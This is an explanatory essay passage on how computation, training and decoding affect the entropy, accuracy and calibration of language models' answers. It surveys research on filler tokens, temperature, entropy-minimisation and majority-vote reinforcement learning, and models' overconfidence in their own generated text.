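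### When the answer stays out of reach

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, limit the predictor by running time instead. They consider every program that can produce probabilities for some data X within T steps. Among these, they choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

For the chosen program, the second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to an observer with that time limit. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures how much structure such an observer can learn. As the time limit grows, epiplexity typically rises and time-bounded entropy falls, because some of what looked random turns out to have a pattern. Finzi and colleagues give an example where this doesn't happen.

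The sharpest case is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Take a seed of 256 bits and a string of a million bits. Only the seed varies, so the Shannon entropy of the string is 256 bits. In their Theorem 9, Finzi and colleagues prove that for polynomial-time observers the time-bounded entropy is between

n − 2 − nε and n + c

where n is the length of the string, c is a constant, and ε is the small advantage that any efficient test has in telling the string from truly random bits. For a good generator ε is negligible, so the string appears to contain about a million bits of randomness. Its epiplexity is close to constant, which means there is almost nothing for the observer to learn. Strictly, the theorem concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the figures here are only an illustration.

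The string almost certainly determines its seed, because there are vastly more million-bit strings than seeds. The seed is therefore implicit information by the definition used here. Trying every seed would find it, but there are about 10⁷⁷ of them. There can't be a fast shortcut either, because anyone who had one could distinguish generated strings from random ones by recovering a seed, running the generator again and checking whether it reproduced the string.

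If someone supplies the 256-bit seed, the observer can run the generator and predict every bit of its output. So 256 bits of new input can remove a million bits of apparent uncertainty.

The theorem assumes that such generators exist, which nobody has proved. Their existence would follow from that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A proof that the generators exist would settle the P versus NP problem, which is still open. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption. If it is true, the claim that computation can extract what is implicit needs a qualification, because some of it can't be extracted in any feasible amount of time.

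The order of prediction can also matter. It is easy to predict the product of two given primes, but it can be hard to predict the primes from their product. Ordinary entropy is the same in both orders. In the same paper, however, Finzi and colleagues prove that for a one-way function that only reshuffles its inputs, the total time-bounded entropy is higher in the hard direction. As a result, no polynomial-time model that fits the easy direction can also satisfy Bayes' theorem. A reasoner with limited computation may therefore be unable to be fully consistent, however well it is trained.

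Finzi and colleagues also tested how much of a fixed answer a language model could learn to work out. They used cellular automata, in which each cell in a row is on or off and a simple rule sets its next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. Given a starting row of 64 cells, the models had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row and the rule determine the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero. The models quickly learned to predict the result under rule 15, which produces repeating patterns. They kept improving with more computation under rule 54 but made no progress under rule 30. With only eight steps of rule 30, a model learned to predict forwards but did worse than the theoretical limit when working backwards.

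These measures apply to sets of questions. The question of whether 8,051 is prime has a fixed yes-or-no answer, which a program could store instead of computing. To call someone's 28% estimate reasonable, we have to consider how their method would do on other numbers too.

### What counts as computation in a language model

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use what earlier layers computed for that token and for the tokens before it. If a model has 60 layers and must answer immediately, it can do at most 60 layers of computation in sequence, whether the question is easy or hard.

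When the model writes a token, the program feeds that token back in at the first layer. The next pass can then build on the result of the last, so writing a hundred tokens allows a chain of several thousand layers. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, although the model can also use its earlier internal results.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate tokens it may generate. With none, it can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. If the number of tokens may grow in proportion to the input length, it can simulate any process with a fixed number of possible states. If the number may grow polynomially, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can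 solve in polynomial time. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues similarly proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a fixed-depth transformer with T intermediate tokens can simulate any logic circuit with T gates.

If five cups in a row are swapped many times, the list of swaps determines where each cup ends up. Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can compute the final order for lists of every length, and a transformer that must answer at once is no more powerful than such a circuit. A model that writes down the order after each swap has only one easy step to do at a time. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on problems of this type and found that intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers. The proofs that transformers can solve these problems step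 by step show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

Some questions about remembered facts also require recalling one fact before another. To name the capital of the country that contains Lake Vänern, a model has to recall that the lake is in Sweden and then that Sweden's capital is Stockholm. To do this in a single pass, it must retrieve the first fact early enough for a later layer to look up the second. If "Sweden" emerges only near the last layer, too few layers may remain to look up the capital, even though the weights contain both facts. If the model writes "Sweden" first, it can use all its layers again to look up the capital.

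Every token requires computation, so "without extra computation" is meaningful only relative to a baseline. A sensible baseline is the answer distribution after a single pass over the prompt, with no intermediate text. Finzi and colleagues count about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token a model processes. A model with 70 billion weights therefore uses about 140 billion operations per token, or 140 trillion for a thousand-token chain of thought. Limiting the length of the reply wouldn't be enough to hold computation fixed, because the model also processes every token of the prompt, and a longer prompt adds computation even if the reply is still one word.

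### Computation with nothing to read

Written reasoning adds both computation and text, so its benefits could come from either or both. To isolate the effect of computation, researchers can place filler tokens between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. The filler is the same for every question, so it has no mutual information with any of the answers, even for a reader who lacks the weights.

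Filler could still help a transformer because the model can work on the question at the filler's positions and use the results at the position that produces the answer, according to a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The computation at each position can't use later tokens, so filler placed before the question wouldn't help. Filler also adds no depth, because the model processes its positions in parallel, each through the same number of layers, and never feeds a result back to the first layer.

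*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a post on work done at Redwood Research, reports early tests in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on problems when asked to write something like "a b c d e" first. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that transformers can learn to benefit from filler tokens. They trained small models on artificial tasks, and on some of these the models did as well with dots as with a real chain of thought. The models needed special training to do this, and the authors cautioned against assuming that larger models would fail as the early ones had.

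Newer models can use filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, and on 3,000 generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each. Greenblatt showed each model ten solved examples and told it to give only the number, with no reasoning. The prompt then stated the problem once, stated it several times, or followed it with a count from 1 to some number.

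Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, got 45% of the competition problems right when given the problem alone. It got 51% right after a count to 300, and the same when the prompt stated the problem five times. A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in a million such tests. The content of the filler hardly mattered, since dots gave 50% and Latin placeholder text gave 51%.

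The effect was larger on arithmetic, but it varied a good deal between models.

| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.5% | 15.0% |

Repeating the problem helped all four of the stronger models here. Counting helped Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made no clear difference to GPT-5.2, and badly hurt Gemini 3 Pro. So extra computation helps only if the model has learned to use it. More computation isn't always better, since Opus 4.5's arithmetic accuracy peaked at 58.7% with a count to 100 and fell to 55.5% with a count to 1,000.

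The longer prompt might have helped for another reason, such as making the question seem to need care. That seems unlikely to explain much of the gain for Opus 4.5, because several kinds of meaningless text worked about equally well and the gain grew fairly smoothly with the amount of text. Greenblatt acknowledges that the benefit may be limited to arithmetic, which even the word problems involve.

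These are the clearest results available on the second half of Karpowicz's claim. The chance of a wrong answer fell although the model received no new input and wrote no reasoning, so the extra computation is the likely cause. Greenblatt measured accuracy, so we don't know whether the entropy of the answers fell by a matching amount.

Filler also helps much less than written reasoning. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same competition problems with up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, compared with 51% after counting to 300. The two conditions differ in both the amount and the kind of computation, so the gap doesn't measure the value of serial steps alone. But it fits the theory, because only written reasoning lets the model build one result on another beyond the depth of a single pass.

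## Can a model be made more certain without knowing more?

The filler experiments lowered a model's error rate by giving it more computation. Lowering the entropy of its answers is much easier, because it only requires changing one setting in the program that picks the tokens.

### Temperature

Engineers call this setting the temperature, T. Before sampling a token, the program raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

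new p = p^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most probable tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. As the temperature approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

Suppose a model gives three one-token answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and on questions of this kind each answer is correct that often. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities to get 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, then divides each by their sum, 0.46, to get 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022.

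| Setting | Probabilities | Entropy | Expected log loss | Chance that the emitted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 0.473, 0.334, 0.193 | 1.497 bits | 1.360 bits | 40% |
| Temperature 1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.295 bits | 1.295 bits | 46% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.783, 0.196, 0.022 | 0.857 bits | 1.471 bits | 53% |
| Greedy decoding | 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | infinite | 60% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the entropy by a third but raises the log loss, so the reduction is unjustified. It also takes almost no extra computation, and greedy decoding even removes the step of drawing a random number. Karpowicz's claim is therefore false if it is about how spread out the model's probabilities are.

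Always giving the top answer makes the fewest errors, as in the earlier example with two answers. Here it raises accuracy from 46% to 60%, even though it makes the probabilities behind the answers less accurate.

The same adjustment would be justified if the model had been underconfident. If the true frequencies were 0.783, 0.196 and 0.022, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the log loss from 0.989 bits to 0.857.

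### Computation stored in the weights

Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, doesn't always produce the most probable reply. Suppose a reply starts with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a reply that has a probability of 30%, although the reply starting with B has a probability of 40%. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, prove that greedy decoding is guaranteed to find the most probable reply only if that reply has a probability above 50%.

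Finding a language model's most probable reply is NP-hard, so no efficient method can always do it unless P = NP. Calculating the probability of a given reply is easy. A search for better replies can therefore require substantial computation, even if the model itself scores every reply.

Several groups had improved models by training them on their own output, even though the data processing inequality means this can't create information. Huang and colleagues use the gap to explain these improvements. They propose that the model contains knowledge that is hard to get out in a single attempt. They define sharpening as any process that moves a model towards the replies it scores most highly by some measure of its own certainty.

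In one version, the researchers sampled 50 replies to each question, kept the one with the highest probability, and trained the model on those replies. The search happened during training and the weights stored its result, so the model then needed only one attempt to do what had previously taken a search through 50 replies.

This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% relative to greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain was 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on school arithmetic. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best checkpoint in each training run.

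The method needs the best reply to be among the samples. If that reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, finding it takes about 1,000 attempts. Huang and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for any method that learns only by sampling and scoring. The method also needs probable replies to be good. In the researchers' tests, correct replies tended to be more probable, but choosing from more samples sometimes reduced accuracy, partly because very short replies can have a high probability while leaving out the reasoning that the problem requires.

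Karpowicz's "computational work" therefore has to include work done during training. If it covers only work done while answering, a sharpened model is a counterexample, because it makes fewer errors with the same prompt and no more computation per token.

### Rewarding a model for being sure

In reinforcement learning, a program has the model write several replies to each question, gives each reply a score called the reward, and adjusts the weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. For mathematics, the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. In 2025, several groups rewarded the model for confidence instead of for matching a reference answer.

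In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 billion parameters on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 coding prompts, without answers. One method sampled four replies to each prompt and gave a higher reward to replies with lower entropy at each token. Another reduced the entropy directly, using one reply per prompt and no reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and RLOO, using the answers.

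| Training | Uses correct answers? | Mathematics average | Coding average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.9% | 22.3% |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1% | 25.4% |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9% | 27.5% |
| Direct entropy reduction | No | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| Reward for low token entropy | No | 42.9% | 27.0% |

Rewarding confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness. However, Agarwal and colleagues decided when to stop training using a validation set with known answers, which is information from outside the model. Later work showed that when training stops matters a great deal.

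The models probably had much of this ability already. In *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, about ten training steps on a single unlabelled example produced substantial gains, and that is too little training to teach a model much mathematics. The researchers had pretrained their own 7-billion-parameter model on data that excluded the test questions, so memorised answers don't explain the result. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports especially large gains for specialised mathematics models that had scored at or near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, although models that already followed instructions improved too.

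Training may sometimes improve a model's score whether it raises or lowers entropy. Wang's *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance* investigates why a small Qwen model gained 27.4% on a mathematics test from a training term that raises entropy, without any reward for correct answers. If raising and lowering entropy can both help models in the same family, part of the low starting score probably came from a fault that many kinds of training would fix, such as giving the answer in the wrong format.

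Rewarding a model for confidence barely improved its accuracy when confidence had little connection with correctness. On Agarwal and colleagues' main mathematics test, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 40.6% to 41.0% with the low-entropy reward, compared with 52.0% when it was trained with RLOO using the correct answers. On a test of predicting an individual's values, a Qwen model's score rose from 65.9% to at most 66.3%.

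### Rewarding agreement

Another approach rewards a model for agreeing with itself. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 64 replies to each test question and took the most common answer as the label. Replies with that answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. It trained the model on the test questions without using the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, and its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

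The AIME result is surprising because the majority answer was initially right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of replies still received the correct reward. The wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the majority answer and correctly received a reward of 0, even when the majority answer was also wrong.

That 92% is less impressive than it sounds. If only about 13% of replies are right, a program that gives every reply a 0 is correct 87% of the time, but a model would learn nothing from those scores. Whenever the majority answer is wrong, every reply that gets a 1 is also wrong.

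Training also took models well past the accuracy of their original majority vote. On one set of competition problems, a smaller Qwen model's average score after training was more than 20 points higher than the score from majority voting over 16 replies before training. Sharpening the model's answers to each question towards the original majority answer can't produce this gain. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one question can change its majority answer to another question.

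Some of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the smaller model solved 26% of the easiest problems in one benchmark and 36% of the medium-difficulty ones, which is odd if weak mathematical ability was holding it back. Its replies to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of them in an average of 624 tokens. Training probably taught it to stop once it had an answer instead of rambling.

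### Where the gains reverse

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, followed this kind of training for longer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as rewarding the correct one, or slightly better. Later, agreement among the model's answers kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning the settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable run collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

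Their theory shows why agreement keeps growing. If the program could fully optimise the reward in each round, it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor each time. With a factor of 2, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real training steps are smaller but also raise the odds of the majority answer. As long as the majority answer to a question doesn't change, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is correct.

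He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with a reward for low entropy. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. On the other three, it changed whether the greedy answer was right.

Rewarding other measures of confidence caused different failures. Rewarding the probability of the whole reply made replies too short, because each extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, since repeated text is easy to predict. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes runs in which a measure of the model's certainty rose while its accuracy on MATH fell to zero.

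He et al. found that training on 32 or 128 problems was stable, but training on 512 or more consistently led to collapse. They also trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model became more certain of those wrong answers but improved on other tests, so the improvement can't have come from learning the content of the labels.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. Some features of a model, such as a general bias towards one number, affect its answers to every problem. All the problems contribute to the training signal for that shared bias, but each problem's answer is strengthened only by that problem's share of the signal. With more problems, the individual answers take longer to settle, so the shared bias has more time to grow. In the extreme case, the model gives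 the same answer to every problem.

In the simplest version of Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers and the program takes three samples. A problem amplifies the shared bias while each answer's probability is between 21% and 79%, and counteracts it outside that range. This fits the finding by He and colleagues that models with higher initial entropy tend to collapse sooner. When Ding removed the shared direction from a small transformer, the collapse disappeared, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory ranked individual runs by risk of collapse, but its yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than always predicting collapse.

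*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared majority-vote training with a version that ignored every wrong majority label. Performance under ordinary training improved and then deteriorated rapidly, while the filtered version remained stable. However, the filter requires knowing which labels are wrong.

### A checker outside the model

A reference answer, a set of program tests or a proof checker can show that an answer the model usually gives is wrong. This verdict was not in the prompt or the weights, so it is new input during training. An ideal reasoner could work out the verdict on a mathematics problem without help, but a limited model might not. Each right-or-wrong verdict provides at most 1 bit of information, but training collects many of them.

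Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three answers, and the second is correct. The table shows the effect of three rounds of training that each double the odds of the rewarded answer.

| | First answer (wrong) | Second answer (right) | Third answer (wrong) | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.30 bits | 1.74 bits |
| Rewarding the majority answer | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.45 bits | 4.12 bits |
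| Rewarding the checked answer | 19% | 77% | 3% | 0.90 bits | 0.37 bits |

Entropy falls in both cases, and further when training rewards the wrong answer. Across many questions where the original probabilities were calibrated, majority training would raise the average log loss from 1.30 to 1.87 bits.

A model can sometimes check its own answers. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a combination is difficult, but checking one takes only arithmetic. Rewarding the model according to its own check of each attempt worked much better than rewarding low entropy. The checks became less accurate around step 200 and then recovered, while the true success rate kept rising. This method gives the model no new fact about the world. It does better than rewarding low entropy because it uses computation to test the answer, and it depends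 on the model being able to do that test. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool to stop a popular wrong answer from gaining a larger share of the vote each round.

### Entropy collapse

Entropy also falls when the reward depends on correct answers. Tokens in successful replies become more probable, so the program samples and rewards them more often, while the alternatives become less probable. Researchers call a severe drop "entropy collapse". They usually measure the average entropy per token, which differs from the entropy of the answers grouped by meaning.

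*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) examined eleven open models from four families. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gains. Performance R and entropy H followed the curve

R = −a × e^H + b

where a and b are constants fitted to each case. When entropy reaches zero, e^H is 1 and performance is b − a. On this curve, a model that has used up its entropy can't improve any further.

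The curve describes training in which nobody intervenes to preserve entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, kept entropy near its starting level by adding a bonus whenever it fell too low. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and it ended higher than in a model whose entropy had collapsed. The relationship between entropy and accuracy also depended on the task. During training on mathematics, lower entropy went with better scores on a coding test (a correlation of −0.89) but with worse scores on AIME 2024 (+0.42).

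verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library, gives results for a method that limits updates to the tokens most responsible for the collapse. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 36.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 21.8% under ordinary GRPO. Raising the sampling temperature is a weaker remedy. According to *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), it delays the collapse without preventing it.

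So improvement doesn't require a fall in token entropy. A model can become more accurate while continuing to vary its wording and its methods.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with a checker teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. They often compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of over 99% on that problem.

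*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) presents the main evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens a model. Across several model families and kinds of task, the trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when given many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. By contrast, training on a stronger model's output did add new patterns of reasoning.

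Pass@k is less reliable at large k because it counts lucky guesses as successes. On a multiple-choice test, enough random guesses will include the right answer to every question. Still, guessing doesn't explain why the original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning.

However, Liu and colleagues reported in *ProRL* (2025) that a longer training run on more varied tasks kept the trained model ahead of the base model across a wide range of k. The trained model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can extend a model's abilities beyond the base model's if it follows a planned sequence of problems (a curriculum).

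A calculation shows how a curriculum could do this. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the original model gets each one right 25% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so there would almost never be a success to reward. If training on easier problems raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model solves the full problem 35% of the time. The original model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it could not complete the solution. Whether this counts as sharpening or a new ability depends partly on how those terms are defined.

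Training also changes how a model arrives at its next token. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimated the entropy of the next token at each layer. In the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the entropy fell below 3.6 bits by layer 10. In the version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 7.2 bits until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. That version settles on a token in a later layer, but this doesn't show whether it can solve problems the original couldn't.

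The evidence that training only sharpens a model, making it more certain without adding knowledge, is strongest when the reward comes from the model's own confidence. When the reward comes from a checker, the conclusion depends on how long the model is trained, which problems are used, and how many attempts the original model gets.

### What training does to calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The pretrained model's expected calibration error, the average gap between the probability it assigned to its answers and how often they were correct, was 0.7 percentage points. After post-training, which included reinforcement learning based on human preferences, the gap was 7.4 points.

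These figures are no longer current, and they are for the probabilities of answer letters. They don't measure whether free-form answers grouped by meaning stay calibrated after instruction tuning.

In newer work, Jin and colleagues compared the average probability per token in right and wrong replies before and after training with a checker. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right replies higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. The model was therefore surer of its mistakes, and its confidence was less useful for spotting them.

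The overconfidence grew with the amount of entropy that the training removed. Penalising entropy made it worse, and rewarding entropy made it milder, especially with a larger bonus. Jin and colleagues' comparison measures how well probability separates right replies from wrong ones. This differs from calibration, and a model could pass either test while failing the other.

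## What happens when a model treats its own words as evidence?

A model can also become more certain during a single reply, without any change to its weights. It predicts each word partly from the words it has already written, and it learned to make such predictions from text that other people wrote.

In pretraining, a model predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and the document's author often had information that the model lacks. Suppose a botanist's account of a remote valley names the most common orchid there. A model with no other information about the valley can still use the name, because the botanist is probably right and the rest of the account will probably be consistent with it. Treating each statement as evidence about the world improves later predictions, so the model learns to do this in training.

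When a model generates text, its own sampled tokens take the place of an author's words. If a user asks about the valley's orchids, the model may have only a vague idea of which species are likely. Once it samples a name, that name is part of the text, just as the botanist's was. If the model still processes the text as if an author had written it, it will build on the name as if it came from someone who had been to the valley. But by the data processing inequality, the name adds no information about the valley.

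### A guess taken for testimony

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and these are the true odds. It samples one answer, writes it down, and then reads it as the word of an expert who is right 95% of the time. If it sampled A, Bayes' rule gives a new belief in A of

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.57 / 0.59 = 97%

The same calculation for B gives 93%.

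| Sampled answer | How often | Belief in it afterwards | Chance that it is right | Entropy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 96.6% | 60% | 0.21 bits | 1.98 bits |
| B | 40% | 92.7% | 40% | 0.38 bits | 2.31 bits |
| Weighted average | | 95.0% | 52% | 0.28 bits | 2.11 bits |

Entropy and log loss both started at 0.97 bits. If a real expert had spoken, both would have fallen to 0.28. Here the entropy fell but the log loss more than doubled, so the drop in uncertainty was unjustified.

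Repetition makes the model more overconfident. After writing A once, it repeats A with a probability of 97%, and if it counts the repetition as a second expert's opinion, its belief in A rises to 99.8%. Real models don't run this calculation with a fixed 95%, so only experiments can show how large the effect is.

### Writing in an expert's voice

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by training it to answer as a knowledgeable person would, which may strengthen its tendency to treat its own words as evidence. In the pretraining data, statements by competent authors were more reliable than other people's, and experts seldom wrote that they had been wrong two sentences earlier. A model that writes like an expert may therefore rely more on what it has just written.

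The training data also contribute to this. An annotator has to find out what is true to write a good answer, but a good "I don't know" also requires finding out what the model knows, which is harder. Examples checked only for truth teach a model to answer correctly when it has the knowledge and to give plausible answers when it doesn't.

One objection to this argument is that experts aren't always reliable, even in their own field. A physicist who calls a method the standard one may be its inventor, and outsiders can't easily check. A good reader would therefore trust expert prose less than the argument supposes, which would shrink the effect without removing it. There is also a simpler explanation for why chatbots rarely take anything back. Authors correct their mistakes before they publish, so good text rarely contains retractions, and a model that imitates it won't produce many either.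 This explanation doesn't account for a rise in confidence, though.

Reasoning models are the best counterexample. In one of the sample chains of thought OpenAI published from o1, its first reasoning model, o1 starts a sentence that needs the degree of a mathematical expression, stops before giving it, and works it out. A model that was only imitating a confident document would have filled in a plausible number. So the habit isn't inherent in generating text one token at a time, and further training can change it.

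### Observations and interventions

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analyzed the problem formally in *Shaking the foundations*. In their smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which leave out what the expert knew. It learns correctly that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

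Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, as the records suggest, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, but it is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the choice of box. When an expert chooses, θ influences a, so the choice is evidence about the location:

P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) × P(θ) / P(a)

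When the model chooses without knowing θ, P(a | θ) equals P(a). The two cancel, as in the earlier proof about a model's own text, and the belief stays where it was:

P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The "do" marks an intervention, an action that the usual hidden causes didn't produce. The model can still learn from what happens next, because finding a frog is an observation.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert in the model's records picked the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three games of twenty rounds, the model counted its own past choices as if the expert had made them, and in two of those games it settled mostly on a wrong machine. In three other games, it treated its choices as interventions. It tried more machines and was mainly playing the best one by the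 end.

The deluded model gets stuck because it counts each of its picks as six-to-one evidence that the chosen machine is better than any given rival. If the machine then pays nothing, that is only three-to-one evidence against it, so the model still ends up more confident in the machine than it was before the pick.

For a language model, the hidden cause is whatever the human author knew or intended that the text doesn't reveal. Ortega and colleagues add that if a model's output enters the next model's training data, the new model will learn to confirm the old one's biases. They also say the problem goes away if the prompt already reveals the hidden cause. For example, if the prompt includes the page that answers the question, the model's own words can't distort its estimate of the answer.

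Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by training the model on situations that its own choices have created. The model predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction, and takes it. The expert reveals the ideal action, and the log loss is computed from the probability the model had given that action. The expert must be available during training. Recordings aren't enough in general, because once the model departs from the recording, nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Ortega and colleagues leave open how to learn from recordings alone.

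### Repeating an answer in the prompt

In an early experiment, Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (*To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, 2024) asked a language model for the capital of the UK after a prompt that stated up to 100 times that another answer to the question is Paris. The probability of London relative to Paris fell only from almost 100% to about 96% after 100 repetitions.

The result was very different when the model was less sure. When asked for the national instrument of Ireland, it gave the harp a probability of 93.6% and the uilleann pipes 6.3%. When the researchers repeated "uilleann pipes" as an answer in the prompt, the harp's probability quickly fell to nearly zero.

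The proposed explanation involves attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much weight each piece of the text gets. In an idealised version with a single attention unit, a question that appeared often in training gets so much weight that the model answers from its stored knowledge. An unfamiliar question gets less weight. If the prompt then repeats a sentence a hundred times, that sentence gets a hundred times the weight of one copy, so the model copies it instead.

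Some change is reasonable here, since a user who mentions the pipes may know something. But the hundredth copy of a sentence adds almost no evidence beyond the first. The researchers wrote the planted answers, so the experiment shows how a model responds to repeated text in general, rather than to its own.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found the same weakness in newer models. It put earlier answers to multiple-choice questions in the conversation, and models became more confident after seeing them, even when the answers were wrong. More than 75% of the models' incorrect choices repeated a mistake from the conversation. The researchers had picked these mistakes at random from the options, so they weren't just errors the models were likely to make anyway.

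*Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models with their failed attempts in context. One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. New solutions stayed measurably closer in structure to the failed attempt. This bias generally persisted when the prompt labelled the attempt as incorrect, although a reliable label should push a reasoner away from it. The effect was strongest in smaller open models and milder in frontier models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, got worse over successive rounds of refining its own answer.

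In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) studied how a model responds to its own repeated answers. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images as well as text, answer 200 mathematical questions about pictures, then reason further and answer again with everything it had written still in its context. After one round, the probability of the answer's tokens rose to nearly 100% and stayed there, but accuracy didn't improve.

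The 100% figure may be an accurate forecast of what the model will write next, because the model does repeat itself, but it is far too high as an estimate of the probability that the answer is true. Reading token probabilities as confidence after the model has stated an answer confuses the two.

### Attachment to a first answer

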